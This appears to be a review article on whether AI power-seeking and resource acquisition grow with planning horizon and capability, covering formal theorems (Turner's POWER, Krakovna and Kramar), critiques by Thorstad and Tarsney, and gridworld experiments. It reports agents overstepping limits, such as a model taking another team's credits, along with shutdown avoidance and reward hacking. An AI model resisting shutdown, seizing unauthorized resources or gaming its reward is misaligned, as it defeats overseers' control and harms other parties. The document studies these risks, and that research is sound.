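# How instrumental and resource-acquiring behavior scales with planning budget and capability

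## What counts as instrumental behavior and what is being scaled

Instrumental behavior is action that an agent takes because it helps reach some further goal. For example, people save money, renew their passports and look after their health before they know where they will travel, because these things help with almost any trip. Since the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that an AI system would usually have reason to gain resources, stay in operation and keep its options open, whatever its goal. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI also assume that such behavior grows stronger as systems plan further ahead or become more capable. This assumption is hard to test because "more capable" covers several quantities that can change separately, and because researchers measure different kinds of behavior.

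### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favorite example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so plans that prevent shutdown score better against its goal than plans that end in shutdown. Extra computing power, or money for chess tutors, would also help it win more games. Self-preservation and resource acquisition therefore follow from the chess goal and the ability to foresee consequences, even though nobody gave the robot either as a goal.

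In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He disliked calling them "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People with very different lives file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of their plans, not because they have a drive to file.

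Bostrom's version already includes the claim that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons. The planning horizon (how many future steps an agent counts when it chooses an action) matters too, because his argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A chess program that counts only its next move gains nothing from still running tomorrow. Bostrom also wrote that the reasons can weaken when extra resources aren't worth what it takes to acquire them, or when rivals already hold them. Mathematicians later turned parts of this into theorems, notably with POWER, Alexander Turner's measure of the average optimal value reachable from a state over a distribution of goals.

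Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argued that power-seeking depends on an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances together, in reply to the objection that most people show no great appetite for power. For most people, trying to start a billion-dollar company makes little sense because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Carlsmith also treated instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could prove false of real systems. Training might produce systems that plan well but never consider plans that involve gaining power, although he suspected that this would be delicate to bring about.

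### Six quantities behind "more capable"

When a researcher reports that some behavior grows with capability, at least six different things may have grown.

| Quantity | Meaning | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How many future steps the agent counts | Nothing else in a planning program; learned habits too, if the agent needs retraining |
| Search budget | How many possible futures a planning program may examine before it acts | Computing time |
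| Reasoning budget | How much text, in tokens (word fragments), a language model may write to itself before it answers or acts | Often the number of actions it takes |
| Length of training | How much practice or data the system has had | Everything the system has learned |
| Number of parameters | How many adjustable numbers the network contains | Training computation, and many skills at once |
| General capability across generations | How well successive models do on broad tests | Size, data, training methods and safety training together |

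The planning horizon is the simplest to describe mathematically. Researchers usually set it with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 point at every step, starting now, or spend five steps building a tool, earning nothing, and then earn 2 points at every step. Earning at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, and building the tool is worth 2γ⁵/(1 − γ). Building the tool is therefore better only when γ⁵ is greater than one half, which happens when γ exceeds about 0.87. Below that value the best policy ignores the tool, even though the agent's goal and surroundings are the same.

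The amount of search can be varied separately, and it allows a cleaner experiment than any other quantity in the table. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how PlaNet, a planning agent, chooses an action by generating many possible action sequences over a fixed number of future steps, predicting with a learned model where each would lead, and estimating its total reward. An experimenter can lengthen the sequences, or have the program try more of them, without changing any learned component.

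Varying the reasoning budget comes close to changing only how much a model thinks, since its parameters stay fixed, but it seldom changes thinking alone. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for autonomous agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked through 161 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. From low to high, Gemini's output rose from 1,659 to 4,342 tokens per attempt, its tool calls rose from 5.9 to 11.6, and its score rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4's output more than doubled, and its score rose by 2.4 points. So an agent with a larger budget reasons longer and also takes more actions, each of which is another chance for it to overstep its authority.

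A limit on the number of actions an agent may take restricts what it can finish, however far ahead it plans. This limit is easy to confuse with the agent's planning horizon because both are counted in steps. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, raised the action limit from 20 to 40 on identical scenarios. Claude Opus 5, which had rarely reached the old limit, gained 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had reached it in 89.2% of rounds, improved from 3% to 13% and spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands.

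Studies that vary model size or training are less controlled. A researcher can compare copies of one network saved at successive points in its training, or small and large models from one family, but the models being compared will have learned different things. Planning ability may also increase with size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined the Qwen-3 family of language models for internal features that represent a word before the model writes it, as when a model picks "an" because of the noun to come. This kind of planning improved with the number of parameters, though even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead. A trend across a model family may thus reflect better planning, wider knowledge, or both. Comparisons between model generations are the hardest to interpret because developers change nearly everything between releases, including how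 they train a model to behave.

### Resources, shutdown and reward hacking

Most of the evidence concerns one of three behaviors: acquiring unauthorized resources or access, resisting shutdown, or reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it raises the score it is trained on (the proxy reward) in ways that lower the outcome its designers want (the true reward) or defeat the purpose of the score.

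*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests the first two behaviors in concrete scenarios. In one, a language-model agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and can move credits from another team without the required approval from finance. In another, it has to preserve a training run that a cost-control program is about to end. It is allowed to save its work and ask for an extension, but it is also able to disable the program. The researchers label what the agent did and make no claim about why. "Power-seeking-like behavior" is a useful name for such acts, meaning an observed gain of resources, access or continuity beyond what someone authorized, whatever the motive.

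Reward hacking is relevant here mainly because reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score, makes it easy to measure. Ngo and colleagues recount a case in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. This gained it no resources and no protection against being switched off. Carlsmith describes the converse, a case of resource acquisition that needed no flaw in the scoring. In a game of hide-and-seek, OpenAI rewarded one team of agents only for staying out of sight and the other only for seeing them. Both teams learned to seize blocks and ramps that carried no reward of their own.

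In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considered a chess robot whose goal is to increase an internal counter of games won. The robot could raise the counter directly and stop playing. Whether it would also resist shutdown depends on whether it looks ahead and whether staying on would let the counter climb higher.

In both reward hacking and power-seeking, a stronger optimizer finds a route that its designers neither intended nor blocked. Growth in reward hacking with capability is therefore some evidence that more capable agents find more unintended strategies. It is much weaker evidence that those strategies will include taking other people's money or disabling an off-switch. That inference also requires that controlling resources or the off-switch would raise the score in the setting at hand, and that the agent can discover this.

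### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Capability is what a system can do; propensity is what it tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the distinction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give it mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard curve from the theory of testing,

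P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band in which the system does well and failure on either side. Offered $10 for certain, $30 at even odds or $500 at one chance in a hundred, a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both miss the option with the best average payoff. Resource acquisition can look like this as well. An agent that never asks for the budget extension it is entitled to will fail at its job, and one that takes the money from another team has gone too far.

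How often researchers see a behavior depends on the agent's ability, tendency and opportunity. Suppose half of an agent's tasks offer an unauthorized shortcut, the agent is able to find and use 40% of these, and it takes 10% of the ones it could use. It then takes an unauthorized shortcut in 2% of tasks. If its ability doubles, the rate rises to 4%, even though its tendency is unchanged. Regulators make a similar distinction. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI calls for developers to examine a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its setting lets it do) as well as its capabilities.

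*Instrumental Choices* shows how much opportunity can affect instrumental behavior. Its tests gave ten models an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. The models were unchanged, so this ninefold rise came from the change in their situation. Comparing models in the same situation reveals differences in their tendencies. For example, when the official route to more budget was closed, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up on two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

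Bostrom's claim about scaling concerns only ability. He argues that if goals are held fixed, a more intelligent agent notices more of its instrumental reasons. A rise in instrumental behavior from one model generation to the next could come from greater ability, from training that changed the model's tendencies, or from developers giving it more tools. A flat or falling rate is just as ambiguous, since safety training can reduce the tendency while ability increases.

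### What "gradual" and "abrupt" mean on a plot

A behavior grows gradually if its rate rises by small amounts across most of the horizontal axis, and abruptly if most of the rise happens within a narrow part of it. Researchers use "phase transition", a term from physics, for a sharp change in the kind of behavior over a small increase in size, training or some other measure of capability. In the curve above, the steepness a determines how abrupt the growth is. As ability goes from one unit below a task's difficulty to one unit above it, the chance of success rises from 27% to 73% if a is 1, and from under 1% to over 99% if a is 5.

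The choice of horizontal axis can change whether a behavior appears to increase gradually or suddenly. If a behavior becomes 10 percentage points more common with every tenfold increase in computation, from 0% at one unit to 60% at a million, the plot is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. On a linear axis, half of the rise happens in the first thousandth of the width, so the plot climbs steeply and then flattens. If the rate instead grows in direct proportion to computation and also ends at 60%, the linear plot is straight, while the logarithmic plot shows nine tenths of the rise in the last of six equal intervals. The same problem arises with planning horizons. Discount factors (γ) of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to horizons of roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, so a change spread evenly over those horizons is compressed into the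 right-hand edge of a plot against γ.

Scoring can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If an agent must get all ten steps of a task right, an improvement from 80% to 95% reliability per step raises its success rate from 11% to 60%. This is one reason researchers dispute whether the "emergent abilities" of large language models are real jumps. Averaging has the opposite effect and can make abrupt changes in individual decisions look gradual. The tool-building agent switches policy at a single point, near γ = 0.87. If it is instead offered twenty tools, one at a time, that take from one to twenty steps to build, it builds 15% of them at γ = 0.8, 30% at 0.9, 65% at 0.95 and all of them at 0.97.

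## What the theorems predict as the planning horizon lengthens

Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, a farsighted agent usually does best by gaining or keeping control over its future, whatever its goal. Researchers disagree about these assumptions and about whether they fit any agent that somebody might build. Most of the theorems also leave open what happens between a very short horizon and a very long one, which makes them hard to apply to questions about scaling.

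### POWER, a measure of control over the future

The theorems mostly describe agents in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for every action in every state. The discount factor γ sets how much later steps count. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

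Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, asked how good a state is for an agent whose goal nobody knows yet. Give every state a random reward between 0 and 1, always from the same distribution D. Find the highest total that an agent could earn starting from state s, and average this over all the possible draws. If V(s, γ) is that average, then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (V(s, γ) − E[D]),

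where E[D] is the mean reward of a single state. Subtracting it removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't influence. The factor in front keeps POWER between 0 and 1 even as γ nears 1 and the total reward grows without limit.

If D is uniform, a state with only one possible future has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move at once to any of k resting places, meaning states where it can stay forever, has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average of the best of k random rewards. Having to wait to reach the resting places lowers POWER. Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers two resting places immediately with one that offers three after a wait of one step. The two-way choice has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount factor. The three-way choice has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only when γ exceeds 2/3. So the horizon affects which state has more POWER,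 even before we ask what the agent will do. The definition is concrete enough that researchers have since measured POWER in small mazes.

### Most goals, at a very long horizon

The main theorem of the 2019 paper concerns environments where every worthwhile future ends in a final state that the agent never leaves. As γ approaches 1, the share of reward functions whose optimal policy ends in a given group of final states equals that group's share of all final states. In a small grid world with eleven final states, if one represents shutdown, the optimal policy avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions. This holds however elaborate the steps needed to prevent shutdown are, because any finite delay becomes negligible compared with an endless future.

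This counting depends on a symmetry in which all states draw their rewards from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they could prove little without it, since someone could tailor a distribution to make any part of the environment attractive. The version they published in 2021 instead counts permutations, meaning all the ways to reassign a reward function's values among the states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) simplifies the result. If the futures open after one action include a relabeled copy of all the futures open after another, and the agent can't get into either region any other way, then at least as many permutations make the first action optimal as the second. In Thorstad's example, an agent chooses between two rooms that are alike except that the right-hand room has one more spot where the agent can stand still, so going right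 is at least as likely to be the better choice.

That result holds at every discount factor, which limits its use for predicting growth. It guarantees the option-rich action a majority or a tie at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but doesn't establish whether the majority grows in between. It also requires an exact copy, which doesn't exist when power takes time to acquire. An agent that settles down immediately stays in one state forever, while an agent that walks three steps first passes through three other states, and no relabeling turns one future into the other. Since acquiring resources nearly always takes time, the results for very long horizons are the relevant ones. Turner and colleagues also relied on an undiscounted result for shutdown.

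Their 2019 paper covers both extremes of the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, an agent cares only about its next state, and no action is favored across goals. As γ approaches 1, how many goals favor an action depends on how many states the agent can then reach and stay in. The paper also proves that instrumental convergence exists only where the share of goals favoring some course of action changes with γ.

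The share of goals that favor the path with more options doesn't have to rise steadily as the horizon lengthens. For example, one path might offer a choice of three states at its second step and then lead to a single resting place, while a rival path offers no choice and leads to a different resting place. At γ = 0, the goals split evenly between the two paths. At middling values, most goals favor the path with the choice. Close to γ = 1, the brief choice hardly matters compared with the endless stay that follows, so the split returns to about even. Long horizons therefore favor lasting advantages over temporary ones.

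### One agent switches, many agents drift

The earlier tool-building example becomes simpler if the agent counts a fixed number H of future steps equally and ignores the rest. Suppose it can earn 1 point per step where it is, or spend three steps fetching a tool and then earn r points per step. Staying earns H points and fetching earns r(H − 3), so fetching earns more once H exceeds 3r/(r − 1), which is six steps when r = 2.

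How much the tool helps depends on the goal. Let r be spread evenly from 1 to 3 across a population of agents with different goals. The share of agents for which fetching the tool is worthwhile is zero up to H = 4.5 and 1 − 3/(2(H − 3)) above that. Each agent switches to fetching abruptly, but agents with different r switch at different horizons, so the share rises gradually. It is 0% at a horizon of 4, 25% at 5, 50% at 6, 75% at 9 and 95% at 33. Thirty more steps add only 2.5 percentage points.

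Turner and colleagues proved a general version of both halves. For a fixed reward function, any two courses of action can swap places in the ranking at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ goes from 0 to 1, where |S| is the number of states (at most 18 swaps for ten states). The number is limited because every course of action in their model eventually repeats itself, so its value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, and two such ratios can cross only a limited number of times. Between crossings, the agent's behavior stays the same.

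The last change in the optimal policy can come at a very long horizon. If the tool yields 1.01 points per step, fetching it is worthwhile only for an agent that looks more than 303 steps ahead. Turner and colleagues use a similar construction to show that, at any γ below 1, the optimal policy for some goal will still change at a higher γ. However, they also show that the share of all goals for which a given course of action is optimal varies continuously with γ and approaches a limit.

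The smooth curve therefore comes entirely from variety among the goals. Agents with the same r would all switch at the same horizon, so a company running a thousand copies of one model with the same goal and the same choice would see a jump instead of a smooth curve.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that much of the argument holds without optimality, which no real agent achieves in a complicated environment. Their simplest example is a position in the video game Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: death by a ghost, a cherry, or an apple. If the agent values them at 10, 5 and 0, it walks into the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple makes it survive. Every assignment of values that leads to death thus has two counterparts that lead to survival, and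 at least two thirds of all assignments favor survival.

The general condition is retargetability. Suppose we can permute the numbers in each setting under which the agent prefers outcomes in group A to get n settings under which it prefers group B, without ever getting the same setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. An agent can meet this condition without maximizing anything. One that picks its final outcome at random meets it, and so does a simple learner that tries actions and remembers the rewards they brought. An agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, doesn't meet the condition.

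The prediction depends heavily on whether the agent's settings describe preferences about moves or about outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, with five possible moves, and suppose that the agent will die unless its first move is down. If the agent has preferences only about which move it makes, at least four fifths of its settings favor some other move, and it dies. If it has preferences about where it ends up, most reward functions favor going down and staying alive. In this case, lengthening the horizon from one step to many reverses the prediction.

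More capable algorithms can explore more of the game, which gives designers more ways to redirect them by changing the rewards. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the game's first room, whatever rewards the designers attach to keys and swords. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as a key, and swapping the values of the two is enough to make it leave the first room. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that is much better at exploring, would discover still more options. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and they expect trained agents to seek power in the real world once their capabilities reach a certain level. They analyzed these cases on paper and did not measure a trend.

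In the tool example, an agent that can't find the tool won't fetch it at any horizon. If agents find it in 40% of runs, the share drops from 75% to 30% at a horizon of 9 steps and from 95% to 38% at 33 steps. Better exploration would then raise the rate far more than a longer horizon could. Turner (2022) reports in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

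Training narrows the goals an agent might have, so counting over all possible goals could be misleading. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead assume that the agent has a random goal from the set that fits its training behavior. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave identically until somebody moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on.

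In the model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly. The proof takes a goal that favors shutdown and swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these recurring states. If the agent's discounted visits to the recurring state add up to more than one, the new goal favors avoiding shutdown. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favor avoiding shutdown.

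The guarantee grows with the horizon because distant states pass this test only when γ is high. Suppose the agent can reach ten resting places, the first in one step, the second in two, and so on up to ten. If it reaches a place at step d and never leaves, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d − 1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 only the nearest place passes, and the theorem guarantees that half of the goals avoid shutdown. At γ = 0.7 four places pass and the guarantee is 80%. At γ = 0.9 all ten pass and the guarantee is 91%, so extending the horizon further does not raise it. These figures are lower bounds, so the true share could already be high at γ = 0.5 and barely change as γ rises.

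Krakovna and Kramar's result depends mainly on one of their stated assumptions, that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain the reward of any state the agent can still reach. A developer who had trained an agent to accept shutdown in many similar situations would expect that training to carry over at least in part. The theorem doesn't account for this, because it treats the reward of an unvisited state as unconstrained, however closely that state resembles a visited one.

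### Whether the theorems support the argument about risk

Thorstad argues that these results don't establish the claim that the argument for catastrophic risk depends on. He separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports the argument, and it is far stronger than the other two. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

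Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. They only conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and their 2019 model doesn't include other agents, which they leave for later work. An agent that resists shutdown is harder to stop if it has a dangerous goal, but its resistance is no reason to think its goal is dangerous.

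The tool example shows when scruples like Thorstad's would hold. Suppose the tool belongs to somebody else, and the agent counts taking it as a one-time loss of c points. With r = 2, taking the tool then gives a higher total once the horizon exceeds 6 + c steps. A scruple worth 10 points moves the switch from 6 steps to 16, and one worth 100 points moves it to 106. Concern for others that works like a fixed penalty therefore only postpones the theft. But if the agent counts the owner's loss as 1 point or more for every step it keeps the tool, or if it refuses to steal under any circumstances, it won't take the tool at any horizon. Thorstad's bank robbery is therefore a good answer for agents whose restraint grows with the stakes or is absolute, but the theorems don't identify those agents.

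Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either adding Dreamland would make agents safe, in which case the problem is easy to solve, or a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case the number of states doesn't predict what it would do.

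If the tool opens nine resting places and staying put offers one, 90% of reward functions favor the tool in the limit of a long horizon. If Dreamland then gains 90 resting places, the figure falls to 9%, although the tool is as useful as before. This seems a decisive reason not to read such fractions as probabilities. The original tool example avoids this problem because its percentages come from an assumed distribution of r, not a count of states, but that assumption is just as easy to change. If r runs from 0 to 2, so that the tool hinders as many goals as it helps, the share of goals that favor the tool is 45% at a horizon of 33 and never exceeds 50%.

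Thorstad also doubts that shuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes reveals much about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more orderings in which some crime ranks first, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He expects capable systems to learn sensible values too, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. That answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, and *Instrumental Choices* found that models with tools do take forbidden shortcuts. Still, he is right that what matters is the distribution of goals that training actually produces, which none of these theorems supplies.

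Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more sympathetic assessment in response to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions, but tries to state what they get right in more general terms. He drops rewards and discount factors, and considers an agent choosing among branches of a decision tree that ends in final outcomes. On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. If one branch offers everything another offers and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If the wider branch extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept some small risk to reach it.

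Most choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and a choice between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. Which branch gives the agent more useful power depends on its goal. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first branch, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of the 11% it would have under the first.

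The tool example is a trade-off of this sort. Fetching the tool gives up three steps of earnings, so neither option contains the other and Tarsney's positive results yield no prediction. He argues that prediction becomes possible again when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The tool example is consistent with this, because a large enough r makes up for a short horizon. At a horizon of 4, fetching the tool is worthwhile for no goals when r is between 1 and 3, but for 97% of goals when r is between 1 and 101.

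Tarsney adds that we may learn little from the tendency about agents in a world like today's, where rivals are strong and seeking power is risky. He leaves open how often an agent would try when its chance of success is limited. The example gives a rough idea if we assume that half of all attempts to fetch the tool end with the agent switched off.

| Steps counted | r from 1 to 3 | r from 0 to 2 | r from 1 to 3, half of attempts end in shutdown |
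|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 33 | 95% | 45% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the attempt fails half the time, it is never worthwhile for an agent with r = 2 or less, however far ahead the agent plans. If greater skill lowers the failure rate from one half to one in ten, the share at 33 steps rises from 40% to 89%.

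## Experiments with agents that plan further ahead

The theorems are of limited use for understanding agents that look ahead a moderate distance. Experiments in small simulated worlds provide some of the missing evidence. They show that a longer horizon changes which positions are valuable and which strategies are worthwhile, but few of them record what an agent does.

### Where options are valuable in a maze

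Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER in gridworlds, simple mazes where an agent moves one cell at a time or stays put. They estimated the average in POWER's definition by sampling many sets of random rewards. For each set, they computed the best policy with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of neighboring states.

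Harris and Suo varied the discount factor γ from 0.01 to 0.99 in their main maze, which has 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next move, so only the number of neighboring cells matters. Junctions all had about equal POWER, more than any other cells, and dead ends had the least. At γ = 0.99, position within the whole maze mattered. A junction within seven steps of every cell had more POWER than one at least ten steps from the far corner. As γ rose, the highest values were concentrated in fewer and more central cells, as they also were in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

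This concentration is relative, since POWER rose in every cell as the horizon lengthened. That rise depends on the agent being able to stay where it is. In the earlier example, where a brief three-way choice leads to a single resting place, POWER instead falls from 3/4 toward 1/2 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

These numbers measure how useful a cell would be to a perfect planner with an unknown goal, not how a trained agent behaves. An agent whose best reward lies in a dead end will go there and stay, however little POWER it has there. In reply to a reader, Harris predicted that an agent's POWER would typically rise as it moves to a well-connected place and fall as it commits to its goal, and suggested checking this by plotting POWER along the agent's path. The maze results support the more limited conclusion that far-sighted agents with different goals have reason to value the same few places,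 which could make them compete.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

Harris and Suo tested this by putting two agents in the 31-cell maze. Agent H stands for a human, and Agent A for an AI that learns much faster. Agent H learns its best policies first. The program then freezes those policies, and Agent A learns its best response to each one. A state is now a pair of positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states. The researchers drew the two agents' rewards independently, so their goals are unrelated.

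Agent H generally had more POWER when Agent A had fewer options. For example, at γ = 0.1, with Agent H in the same cell, its POWER was 0.680 when Agent A was in a corridor and 0.653 when Agent A was at a junction. Across all 961 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54. When the agents had identical goals, their POWER matched perfectly.

However, the conflict did not grow with the horizon. At γ = 0.99 the correlation was weaker, at −0.32. Harris and Suo also ran a version in which the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so one could block the other. In that version, the correlation was −0.45 at both discount factors.

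The longer horizon did create a new way for one agent to gain at the other's expense. With blocking possible and γ = 0.99, Agent A had its highest POWER when Agent H was in a dead-end corridor and Agent A was two steps from being able to trap it there. At γ = 0.1, the chance to trap Agent H had no visible value, and both agents were worse off next to each other. Harris and Suo recall that the effect appeared "fairly abruptly" somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they did not publish the data. Even so, the effect could have grown gradually as the planning horizon lengthened by dozens of steps.

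Some of the conflict comes from the way the experiment defines rewards. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so every move by Agent H changes the rewards available to Agent A. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position and the correlation would have been zero. The choice is reasonable because people affect one another's welfare, but the correlation of −0.54 can't be carried over to other settings. Harris and Suo also found in early tests that the results depended fairly strongly on the policy they assumed for Agent A while Agent H was learning. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples.

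### The cost of searching deeper

Value iteration is practical in a small maze because the program can store a value for every state. A larger world has too many states for this, so a planning program has to examine possible futures from its current state. If 10 actions are available at each step, an exhaustive search covers a million sequences to look six steps ahead and ten million to look seven, so computing power has to grow exponentially for depth to grow steadily.

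The tool-fetching example shows how this affects a scaling curve. The last column below repeats the earlier population of agents, whose gain from the tool ranges from 1 to 3 points per step.

| Search depth | Sequences with all 10 actions | Sequences with 3 actions kept at each step | Agents for which fetching the tool pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 | 0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 | 25% |
| 6 | 1 million | 729 | 50% |
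| 7 | 10 million | 2,187 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 19,683 | 75% |
| 33 | 10³³ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 95% |

Going from depth 5 to depth 6 takes ten times the computation and adds 25 percentage points. The next tenfold increase adds 12.5 points, and going from depth 9 to depth 33 adds 20 points for 10²⁴ times the computation. So if an agent searched exhaustively, exponential growth in computing power would not produce exponential growth in resource-seeking.

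Practical programs avoid most of this computation by pruning, or dropping unpromising branches early. A program that keeps three of the ten actions at each step can search to depth 12 with 531,441 sequences, about half as many as exhaustive search needs for depth 6. But the pruning rule also determines which plans the program can find. Fetching the tool yields no reward for three steps, so a rule that keeps only the actions with the best immediate reward would discard the plan at the start, and searching deeper would not recover it, though a rule learned from past successes might keep it.

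Programs also save computation by stopping the search at a modest depth and using a learned estimate of later reward. With a perfect estimate, one step of search is enough. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof that an agent acts optimally over the whole future if it maximizes its next reward plus the true value of the state it reaches. If the tool yields 2 points per step, such an agent fetches it after searching one step ahead, while a program that searches five steps without an estimate stays where it is. Search depth is therefore a poor guide to foresight when comparing programs with different value estimates. Language models raise a similar problem because text that a model writes to itself can serve as a form of search, on top of what it has already learned.

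### Planning with a wrong model of the world

A longer plan also depends on more predictions, so planning further ahead can hurt when the predictions are poor. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) splits an agent's loss of value into the part caused by ignoring consequences beyond its planning horizon and the part caused by planning with a flawed model of the world. Lengthening the horizon reduces the first part but can increase the second.

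The Blackwell discount factor is the value of the discount factor γ above which the best policy for a given goal no longer changes. An agent already at this value gains nothing by looking further ahead, and if its model is wrong, doing so only makes it more exposed to the errors. In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) study this exposure when an agent has to predict outside events it can't control, such as patients arriving at a hospital. They prove an upper bound on the loss in which the prediction error is multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. They also note that earlier studies tend to find a U-shaped loss, lowest at an intermediate discount factor.

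Missing information can also reduce the benefit of a long horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states each, then hid information by making several states look the same to the agent. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of distinguishable states fell. When all ten states looked alike, the agent's best strategy was to pick the action with the highest immediate reward.

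They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with ten agents for each combination. With clean sensors, agents with the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, agents with shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents had no resources to gather, so the experiment measured competence rather than power-seeking.

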